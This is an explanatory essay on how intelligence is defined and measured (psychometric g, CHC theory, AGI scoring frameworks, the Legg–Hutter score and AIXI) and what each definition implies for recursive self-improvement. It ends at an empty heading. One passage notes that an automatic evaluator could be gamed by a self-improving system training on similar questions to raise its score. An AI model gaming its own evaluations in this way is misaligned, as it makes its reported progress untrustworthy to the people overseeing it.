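# Defining intelligence and formalising self-improvement

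## Why is intelligence hard to define?

Intelligence is the everyday word for what makes one person, animal or machine better than another at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have argued over its definition for more than a century, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers for decades, but neither group has agreed on one. The dispute affects how to assess the prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine could build a more intelligent one, which could build a better one still, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whether the prediction holds depends partly on what a machine has more of when it becomes "more intelligent", and this differs from one definition to another.

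*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, considered judgement central to intelligence. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Among AI researchers, Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank defined it as getting better over time. A machine that solves hard problems but never improves is therefore intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Schank's.

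### Definitions, measures and benchmarks

People often confuse definitions, measures and benchmarks of intelligence. A definition is a statement of what intelligence is, a measure is a rule that assigns it a number, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks.

Human intelligence testing has a definition, a measure and a benchmark. Fifty-two experts signed a statement defining intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning and learning quickly, among other things. The measure is the intelligence quotient (IQ). Testers at first divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, as Legg and Hutter recount in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern testers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. The benchmark is the set of puzzles and vocabulary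 questions in a particular edition of the test. A critic can accept the definition and reject the measure, or accept both and object to the questions.

Connecting a benchmark back to a definition requires a separate argument. GSM8K, for example, tests language models, the AI systems that produce text, on grade-school mathematics word problems. The score is the share of exactly matching answers, and people read it as evidence about "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test supports such a reading. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these benchmarks, 78 per cent came with a definition of what they tested, but 48 per cent of those definitions were contested, and only 53 per cent of the articles contained any evidence of construct validity. "Reasoning"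 and "harmlessness" therefore present similar problems to "intelligence".

A definition also does not always lead to a measure. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that one can often rank two systems on some property without having a natural unit for it. For example, someone can think a crow is cleverer than a pigeon without knowing how many times cleverer. Wang adds that some pairs of systems may have no ranking at all.

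### Four sources of disagreement

Some definitions treat intelligence as a capacity inside the system, others as a record of how well the system performs. The psychologist Hans Eysenck distinguished three senses of the word: intelligence A is the biology of the brain, intelligence B is its expression in everyday behaviour, and intelligence C is performance on mental tests. A gifted child who never went to school might have high intelligence A but score poorly on the tests that measure intelligence C.

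The most famous statement in favour of defining intelligence by recorded performance is from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring meant this as a narrow starting point, to hold until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and he began extending it towards an underlying capacity in the same article. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on another, which he took as a sign of a common factor. He compared that factor to power in physics, the amount of work a thing can do in a given time, and compared special abilities such as arithmetic to machines that run on the power. On his account, competent US Army surgeons who scored low on the Army's tests had the skill but had acquired it relatively late.

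Whether intelligence is a single capacity behind success on many tasks or just a record of that success matters for self-improvement. If there is such a capacity, good results on tested tasks are some reason to expect good results on untested ones, including the design of AI systems. A record alone gives much less reason to expect this. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators need a model's observable scores across many tasks of varying difficulty, and that a further quantity called intelligence adds nothing to them. As evidence, they show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This evidence against a single capacity is modest, because Boring would also have expected the rankings to differ, since every test also draws on special abilities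 of its own.

Intelligence is also hard to define because people must decide which tasks count, and for how much. Wang lists four options: one telling task (chess and theorem proving have both been used), a selected battery, every task the system could solve, or some higher-level task such as learning new skills. If there is more than one task, the tasks must be weighted, and the weights can change the ranking. Suppose system A scores 90 per cent on arithmetic and 30 per cent on planning, while system B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights A wins, 60 to 55. If planning counts three times as much as arithmetic, B wins, 57.5 to 45. The scores don't determine which weighting is right. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the same difficulty arises in comparing people, since cultures prize different abilities, and they doubt that a truly objective comparison is possible.

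Definitions also differ on whether intelligence is the ability to learn, existing skill, or both. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon counted both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person already has. Woodrow's phrase leaves out the knowledge. Wang expresses the difference using S(t), a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and S′(t), the rate at which that ability changes. A pocket calculator has a high S(t) for arithmetic and an S′(t) of zero. An ordinary machine-learning system has a positive S′(t) during training, which falls towards zero as training finishes. Wang would reserve the word "intelligence" for the rate and call the level "skill". In humans the two usually go together, because people start life from roughly similar points, so whoever knows more at thirty probably learned faster. Machines have no common starting point, so a high score alone isn't evidence of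 how a machine acquired its skill.

Finally, researchers disagree about whether humans should set the standard for intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive skills, on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter think a human standard is too narrow. Remembering digits and doing arithmetic once looked like hallmarks of intelligence, but they are trivial for a computer. Human habits can also bias tests of animals. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell, so a person who tests them with pictures will underrate them.

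These choices lead to different verdicts on the same machine. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on human mental abilities, learning efficiency, or ranked levels of capability. Under a fifth family of definitions, based on economic value, it couldn't be judged without data on how much labour the systems replace. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact results are open to challenge, but it is hard to explain the differences between them by a lack of facts about the systems.

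### Whether anyone needs a definition

Legg and Hutter think it is too early to give up on a definition. They found three recurring features in the definitions they collected: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these by defining an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals across many different environments. They add that the definition already covers learning, because an agent that learns will succeed more widely. The definition is neat, but it implicitly puts success ahead of learning, since Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" counts only so far as it brings success.

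Looking for the correct definition of intelligence may be a mistake. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that there is no right way to replace a loose everyday concept with an exact one, only more and less satisfactory ways. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's four criteria, which are similarity to the everyday notion, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as a person's time over 100 metres would be exact and simple but would fail on similarity. Some loss of similarity can be worthwhile, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as "fish" to get a concept that supported better laws. Chen hopes to find a single best definition of intelligence by this method. Carnap's own main example suggests that there may not be one, since he concluded that "probability" covered two separate concepts and that no broader concept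 included both.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed starting with an imprecise definition of intelligence and sharpening it along the way. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* gives his reply to several experts who had refused to predict when "human-level" AI would arrive because, they said, the term had no clear meaning. He pointed out that self-driving cars improved even though nobody had a precise definition of one. It was unclear, for example, whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. His working definition of intelligence was an agent's power to steer the world towards its preferences, divided by the resources it uses.

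The analogy is a good defence of research without definitions, but a weaker defence of arguments without them. Car engineers had accident rates and other precise figures to guide them, as Muehlhauser noted, and needed only to know whether this year's car did better than last year's. The prediction about self-improvement is an inference that a more intelligent system will be able to create one that is more intelligent still. This inference fails if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through, which can happen unnoticed when the word is vague.

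Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" and talk about generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs. This avoids assuming a hidden capacity, but someone still has to decide how much weight each task gets, because their figures are averages over a distribution of tasks.

### Kinds of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" is about as hard to define as "intelligence". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the term applied to everything from a model that rereads its own draft to a system that conducts AI research. In their definition, a system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, and an evaluator determines what counts as better. The evaluator might be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. Rereading a draft improves the draft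 but doesn't change the system, so the relevant cases here are those that change the system or produce a new one.

The simplest way for a system to improve is to run faster, on more hardware or with more efficient code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs for speed and then rewrites itself. The first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Buying extra memory doesn't make a system better at improving itself either, but engineering a new and faster kind of memory would.

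A model can also train on its own output. It produces many answers, an evaluator picks the good ones, and a training run adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make such answers more likely. Chen and colleagues report that this works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and works less well where it can't.

The system can also edit its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, stored memories and code around a language model that turn it into an agent, able to act towards a goal. Many papers call this a harness. Because the scaffold is ordinary text and code, the agent can read and rewrite it while the weights stay fixed, and the changes persist into the next task.

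The most ambitious kind of self-improvement is building a successor, a new system that replaces the old one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, takes "recursive self-improvement" to mean this kind, in which an AI designs and creates a better AI, which then does the same.

Any of these can happen once and stop. Yampolskiy writes that for the process to be recursive, the system has to get "better at getting better". *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives a more mechanical version of this test. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the meta-harness as whatever rewrites the harness. For recursive self-improvement in the full sense, the meta-harness must be part of the system and must itself improve. The campaign, an AI project in biology, did not meet this condition because its meta-harness was a human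 team of one researcher and the software's developers.

### What the "self" is

If a program replaces most of its code in each generation, it is unclear whether it has improved *itself*. Yampolskiy raises this puzzle and suggests saying instead that the system creates a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a similar distinction. In the "easy" version, AIs take over from human researchers and train new models from scratch. In the "hard" version, a system rebuilds its own architecture and keeps all its memories and goals. One commenter couldn't see the difference between making a new version of oneself and making a successor, which is a fair response if memories and goals don't matter to the question.

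The more pressing difficulty is deciding where the system ends. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, while people still chose the goals. Claude alone is a tool that helps people build its replacement, but the company as a whole, with its staff, models and computers, is a system that uses its own products to improve itself. Yampolskiy (2015) drew the boundary narrowly and did not count human–AI teams as self-improving, because the scientists in them stayed the same. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws it widely, treating self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include people and laboratories. On this view, improvements that circulate among several organisations can amplify one another even when no single organisation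 could sustain self-improvement on its own.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether the "self" is the AI system alone or also includes the people working with it. Among the definitions collected by Cunningham (2026) in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* are two from Jack Clark of Anthropic: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI system designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak loops of the prosaic kind, which include humans, as arguably already under way. Evidence for the prosaic version is easy to mistake for evidence of the maximalist one, because a laboratory may be speeding up thanks to a model that could make no progress on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore insists on specifying how much humans are involved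 and at which points. Salvaggio (2026), a sceptic, makes the same point in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that each round needs a signal to guide it, and that if people outside the model supply that signal, the model is not the whole of the "self".

### Four questions for any definition

A definition of intelligence can support an argument about self-improvement, undermine it or have no bearing on it. Four questions help to tell which.

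1. Does it count building AI systems among the tasks? I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion relied on treating machine design as one more intellectual activity. Binet's original test had children name parts of the body, count coins and compare weights. A system could improve enormously on tasks like those and be no better at AI research, unless some further fact connects the two.

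2. Does its scale reach beyond human level, with meaningful ratios? The claim that a more intelligent system can design a *proportionately* more intelligent one requires a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something. IQ gives a person's standing relative to a group, so an IQ of 200 is not double an IQ of 100. The scale in *A Definition of AGI* runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and 100 per cent is the level of the well-educated adult, so nothing on it can represent a machine far beyond that level.

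3. Can the thing measured change itself? Boring believed that tested intelligence was largely settled by the age of five. For Wang, intelligence comes from a system's design and stays roughly constant, while training adds only skill. An AI that taught itself to be a superb programmer would, by Wang's definition, be no more intelligent than before. It would have to redesign the way it learns, and Wang sets aside systems whose ability and rate of learning both keep rising as a merely theoretical possibility. If intelligence means the level of performance, the same AI has plainly become more intelligent.

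4. Can the score be computed? A self-improving system needs an evaluator to choose between one version and the next. Some definitions are exact and still can't do that job: the Legg–Hutter score, which formalises success across all computable environments, is one that no program can calculate exactly. Anyone who wants to use such a definition has to put a computable stand-in in its place, usually a benchmark, and then has to show that gains on the stand-in are gains in the thing itself.

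## Can intelligence be defined by human mental abilities?

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, defines intelligence by testing many people on many tasks and looking for patterns in their scores. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and music. Later researchers found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in nearly every collection of mental tests. Spearman concluded that every test drew on one general ability, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that test.

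### Inferring g from test scores

Psychologists infer g from correlations between test scores. If two tests have a correlation of 1, a person's score on one predicts their score on the other exactly, while at 0 it doesn't help predict the other score. Factor analysis works back from a table of correlations to a small number of unseen variables, or factors, that could have produced it.

Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. With loadings a for vocabulary, b for arithmetic and c for puzzles:

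- a × b = 0.56
- a × c = 0.48
- b × c = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a = 0.8. Then b = 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, and c = 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, an average of about 50 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical figure for human tests.

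This calculation doesn't show that g exists, because with three equations and three unknowns, almost any three positive correlations would have produced an answer. Adding a fourth test makes the theory testable, because it gives six correlations but only four loadings. If the fourth test had a loading of 0.5, for example, it would have to correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. In real scores, some pairs of tests often correlate more strongly than a single shared factor allows, so psychologists added further factors, each common to a group of similar tests.

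### What g describes

A g score, like an IQ, measures a person's standing relative to the other people who took the tests. If everyone gained ten points on every test, the correlations and loadings would stay the same. If everyone had identical abilities, factor analysis would have no variation from which to find g, though each person could still reason. Factor analysis therefore describes how people differ, and it takes further evidence to show that g corresponds to anything inside one person's mind.

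Some critics argue that g is a statistical artefact. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests could all correlate positively without any general ability. If the mind contains 1,000 independent elements and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, and factor analysis will produce a strong g. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, separate abilities come to correlate because they help one another develop, as when reading builds knowledge and knowledge makes reading easier.

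Defenders of g reply that if it were an artefact, it would change with the choice of tests. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, as Krakauer reports, and g predicts school results, job performance and health. So g isn't a quirk of one set of tests, but it could still have many causes, because Thomson's theory predicts the same agreement. In his theory, a large set of tests draws on nearly all the elements, so any two large sets measure nearly the same total.

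What g reflects matters to anyone who wants to make a mind more intelligent. If it reflects one underlying property, such as processing speed, as the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed, improving that property should raise many abilities at once. If g is only an index, like the average of a country's prices, there may be no single thing to improve.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Most psychologists now describe mental ability with a hierarchy of factors. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, g is at the top, a number of broad abilities are in the middle, and many narrow ones, such as induction and spatial scanning, are at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn identified many of the broad abilities but did not place a general factor above them. John Carroll did so in 1993, after surveying decades of factor-analytic studies. The broad abilities include:

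- fluid reasoning, or solving unfamiliar problems
- acquired knowledge
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing
- short-term memory
- long-term memory
- processing speed
- visual and auditory processing
- smell, touch and the control of movement

The list summarises which test scores cluster together in humans. It does not show which abilities every intelligent system must have, so machines' abilities might cluster differently.

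### Scoring machines against people

AI researchers have adopted both the psychometric habit of comparing each test-taker with a human population and the CHC list itself. Levels of AGI, a framework that Morris and colleagues at the company Google DeepMind first presented in 2023, uses the comparison with a population. It rates a system on performance and on generality, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it as defining as the "range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". Above "no AI" and "Emerging", the performance levels are:

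- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than all humans

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a narrow Virtuoso system. The framework rated general systems of about 2024 no higher than Emerging. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework allows only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. They propose five, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

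Percentiles also require data on how people perform on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Levels of AGI, argues that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and leave out parts of human cognition. It proposes a list of the mental faculties that an AGI should match, which brings it closer to the CHC approach.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, takes its list from CHC theory. To compare a model with a well-educated adult, it scores ten abilities worth ten points each, and splits those into narrower abilities with points of their own. Reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), understanding other people's mental states (2), planning (1) and adapting to unstated rules (1). The paper specifies tasks and gives examples, but deliberately stops short of a fixed set of questions, so it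 offers a definition and a measure without a benchmark. Graders judge by hand, with the best tests available at the time, whether a model can do each task. The published scores are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
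| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged". GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, because its weights did not change after training. They add that strengths can hide weaknesses. For instance, a model that can keep a very long text in working memory may seem to remember a project, but relying on working memory becomes impractical over weeks of work.

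Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, expects the gaps to close soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that the gap in memory storage needs a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering can probably close the others. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028.

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals are of little use for judging current systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. It found that the model had done well on several tests but had not been directly evaluated on others, and concluded that no test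 of AGI is generally accepted.

### Objections to the scoring

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but gives half of the total score to the senses and movement, so a system with full marks for thinking and none for sensing or moving would score 50 per cent. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out touch and movement. Aguilera Briones notes that although CHC theory is independent of AI, the later decisions about weights and how to adapt the tests are not.

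Adding up the points also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 per cent while being unable to form any new memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *Coherence Based Measure of AGI* proposes changing the formula instead. The ordinary average of 100 and 0 is 50, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0, and other kinds of mean fall in between. Averaging over a range of such means penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score to about 24 per cent. Like the higher score, this one depends on a choice about how heavily to penalise imbalance. The right penalty depends on the job. A system that can't hear is no worse at proving theorems, while one that can't remember yesterday's results may be much worse at running a laboratory.

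Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that putting two abilities on the same numerical scale doesn't make their points equivalent. A five-point gain in mathematics need not represent as much improvement as a five-point gain in hearing.

The forum post *A Bad Definition of AGI* complains that GPT-5 lacks something that most humans have and nobody has managed to define. The complaint is vague, but it identifies a real limit of checklists, which reveal only gaps in the abilities their writers thought to include. Designers of tests for humans can partly rely on the abilities they omit correlating with those they include. Whether designers of tests for machines can do the same depends on how machine abilities correlate.

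### Do the same abilities go together in machines?

Researchers can run a factor analysis on AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The general factor they find usually explains more of the variation in scores than it does in humans. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor accounting for 65.6 per cent of the variation across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks, while Krakauer found 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Burnell and colleagues' earlier study of 29 models found three factors instead of one, though these correlated with one another.

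The general factor among models is strong partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, a study of people aged three to thirty would find a very strong g because the older ones would do better on every test. Krakauer corrected for this by predicting each model's score from its release date and analysing only the deviations from that prediction. The general factor still accounted for 77 per cent, so release dates don't explain most of it. Other possible causes are that models train on much the same internet text, that some companies use more computing power than others, and that developers aim for high scores on known benchmarks. None of these requires a general ability inside the models, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) accordingly calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

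The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among later ones, after companies began building models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained four models, too few to confirm a change.

A strong general factor is compatible with GPT-5's uneven profile. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 5, 6 and 7 in vision. The correlation is perfect, yet every model is far worse at vision. If all three scored zero in vision, the scores would not vary, and the analysis could not include vision. Correlations show whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, but not whether a single model is equally good at both. Profiles of people don't have this problem to the same degree, because testers set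 the average person's score to the same value on every test.

Tests may also measure different things in machines than in humans. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, has one of the highest g loadings of any human test. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. A low score on the original version may therefore reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour on related tasks. The two rankings did not match, and for racism and sexism they ran in opposite directions.

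The general factor among models is still a reason to expect that a company's next model, if trained on more data and computing power, will improve on most benchmarks together. Combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on this pattern. The factor is much weaker evidence that a system editing its own scaffold would improve in the same way, because the correlations come from comparing models that people trained, not from following one system as it changed itself.

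### What human abilities imply about self-improvement

AI research is not among the CHC broad abilities or the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues instead define "Recursive AI" as a system that can do all of AI research and development without human input, and so create much more advanced systems. They say that this and other strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. Leaving out AI research fits their standard, a well-educated adult, because most such adults can't do it. A machine could therefore score 100 per cent and be no better at AI research than they are, while a machine that can't process sound would score lower but could still be an excellent AI researcher.

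A machine that scores high on tests of human mental abilities might also do well at AI research, because that research uses mathematics, reasoning and memory, and g predicts job performance in people. But Reynolds argues that using human categories to choose a machine's tests doesn't establish that its scores relate to one another, or to outside tasks, as human scores do. To find out, someone would have to compare machines' ability scores with their results in actual research.

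*Levels of AGI* gives a less definite answer, because it depends on which tasks a Superhuman general system must do better than all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the general category as a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. If AI research is one of these tasks, a Superhuman system is by definition better at it than any human. Good's premise that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines would then follow from the definition, and the remaining uncertainty would be whether anyone can build a machine that meets it.

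A system can change its own ability scores. Its g score depends partly on who else took the tests, but abilities such as memory storage do not. Storage is the ability on the list most closely tied to self-improvement, since a system that can't retain what it learns has to start again each session. But a score of zero for storage doesn't rule out self-improvement, because a model with fixed weights can help train a successor.

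Changing the scaffold can also affect scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether the system became more intelligent depends on whether the scaffold counts as part of the system.

The score from *A Definition of AGI* can be obtained, but it is a poor evaluator for a self-improving system. Human graders may disagree, and they would be too slow for a system making thousands of small changes to itself. Automatic tests would be faster, but a system could raise its score by training on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest guarding against this by rephrasing the questions.

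The greatest weakness of this approach is that its scales end at or just above human level. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and could still earn no more than ten. If a system with full marks made itself a much better mathematician in each of five successive versions, its mathematics score would stay at ten. Its total could rise only through improvements in weaker abilities, such as recognising musical rhythms, even if it surpassed every living mathematician. A flat score near 100 per cent is therefore no evidence that self-improvement has stopped. The scales can still show which human abilities a system lacks.

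Percentiles also have an upper limit, since a system can't outperform more than 100 per cent of people. *Levels of AGI* puts every system past that point in a single category, whether slightly or vastly better than the best human. *From AGI to ASI* extends the human comparison by describing superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This adds higher levels, since a machine could match a team, then a company, then a whole research field. But the comparison doesn't measure the distance between those levels, so it can't show whether each new system is *proportionately* more intelligent than the last.

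## Can intelligence be defined as success in every environment?

Scales that compare machines with people stop being useful once machines approach human level. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale with no human reference point, so they formalised their definition of intelligence as success at reaching goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives every agent a Legg–Hutter score between 0 and 1. Chen considers this kind of definition among the closest to a consensus on what intelligence is in people, animals and machines.

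### Building the score

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

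Formally, an agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The definition of an agent doesn't depend on what happens inside it, so π can stand for a program, a person or an enormous table of ready-made answers.

Measuring success requires deciding how much early rewards count compared with later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then someone has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments in which the rewards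 over an agent's whole life add up to at most 1. The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, so V lies between 0 and 1.

The score covers every computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

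They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has a very high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The K of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^−K. That is 1/4 for 2 bits and 1/1,024 for 10 bits. The score multiplies the agent's value in each environment by that environment's weight, and adds up the results:

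Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. The weights add up to at most 1 because Legg and Hutter encode programs so that no program is the beginning of another.

An environment's weight depends only on its complexity, not on how difficult it is. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy, while Go has short rules and is very hard to play well.

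The formula produces some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has a very low score because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

### The agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as a mathematical definition of the problem that AI is trying to solve. If an agent knew exactly which environment it was in, it could simply choose the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers all computable environments at once:

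1. It starts by giving each environment a probability of 2^−K.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others.
3. It works through every possible future sequence of actions and responses, averages the rewards over all the environments using their current probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

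AIXI maximises the Legg–Hutter score almost by definition, because its starting probabilities are the weights in the score. This makes it the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets each note by answering "Yes", so an intelligent player will be saying "Yes" every time by the thirteenth note. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

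No program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one that works requires ruling out every shorter one, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. A search can find shorter programs without establishing that it has found the shortest. The score is therefore incomputable, and so is AIXI, which uses the same weights.

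Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which in a sense he defines performs at least as well as any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most time *t*. Its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. Even for 100-bit programs, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 10³⁰ times *t*. *From AGI to ASI* says that other approximations of AIXI also improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

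### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

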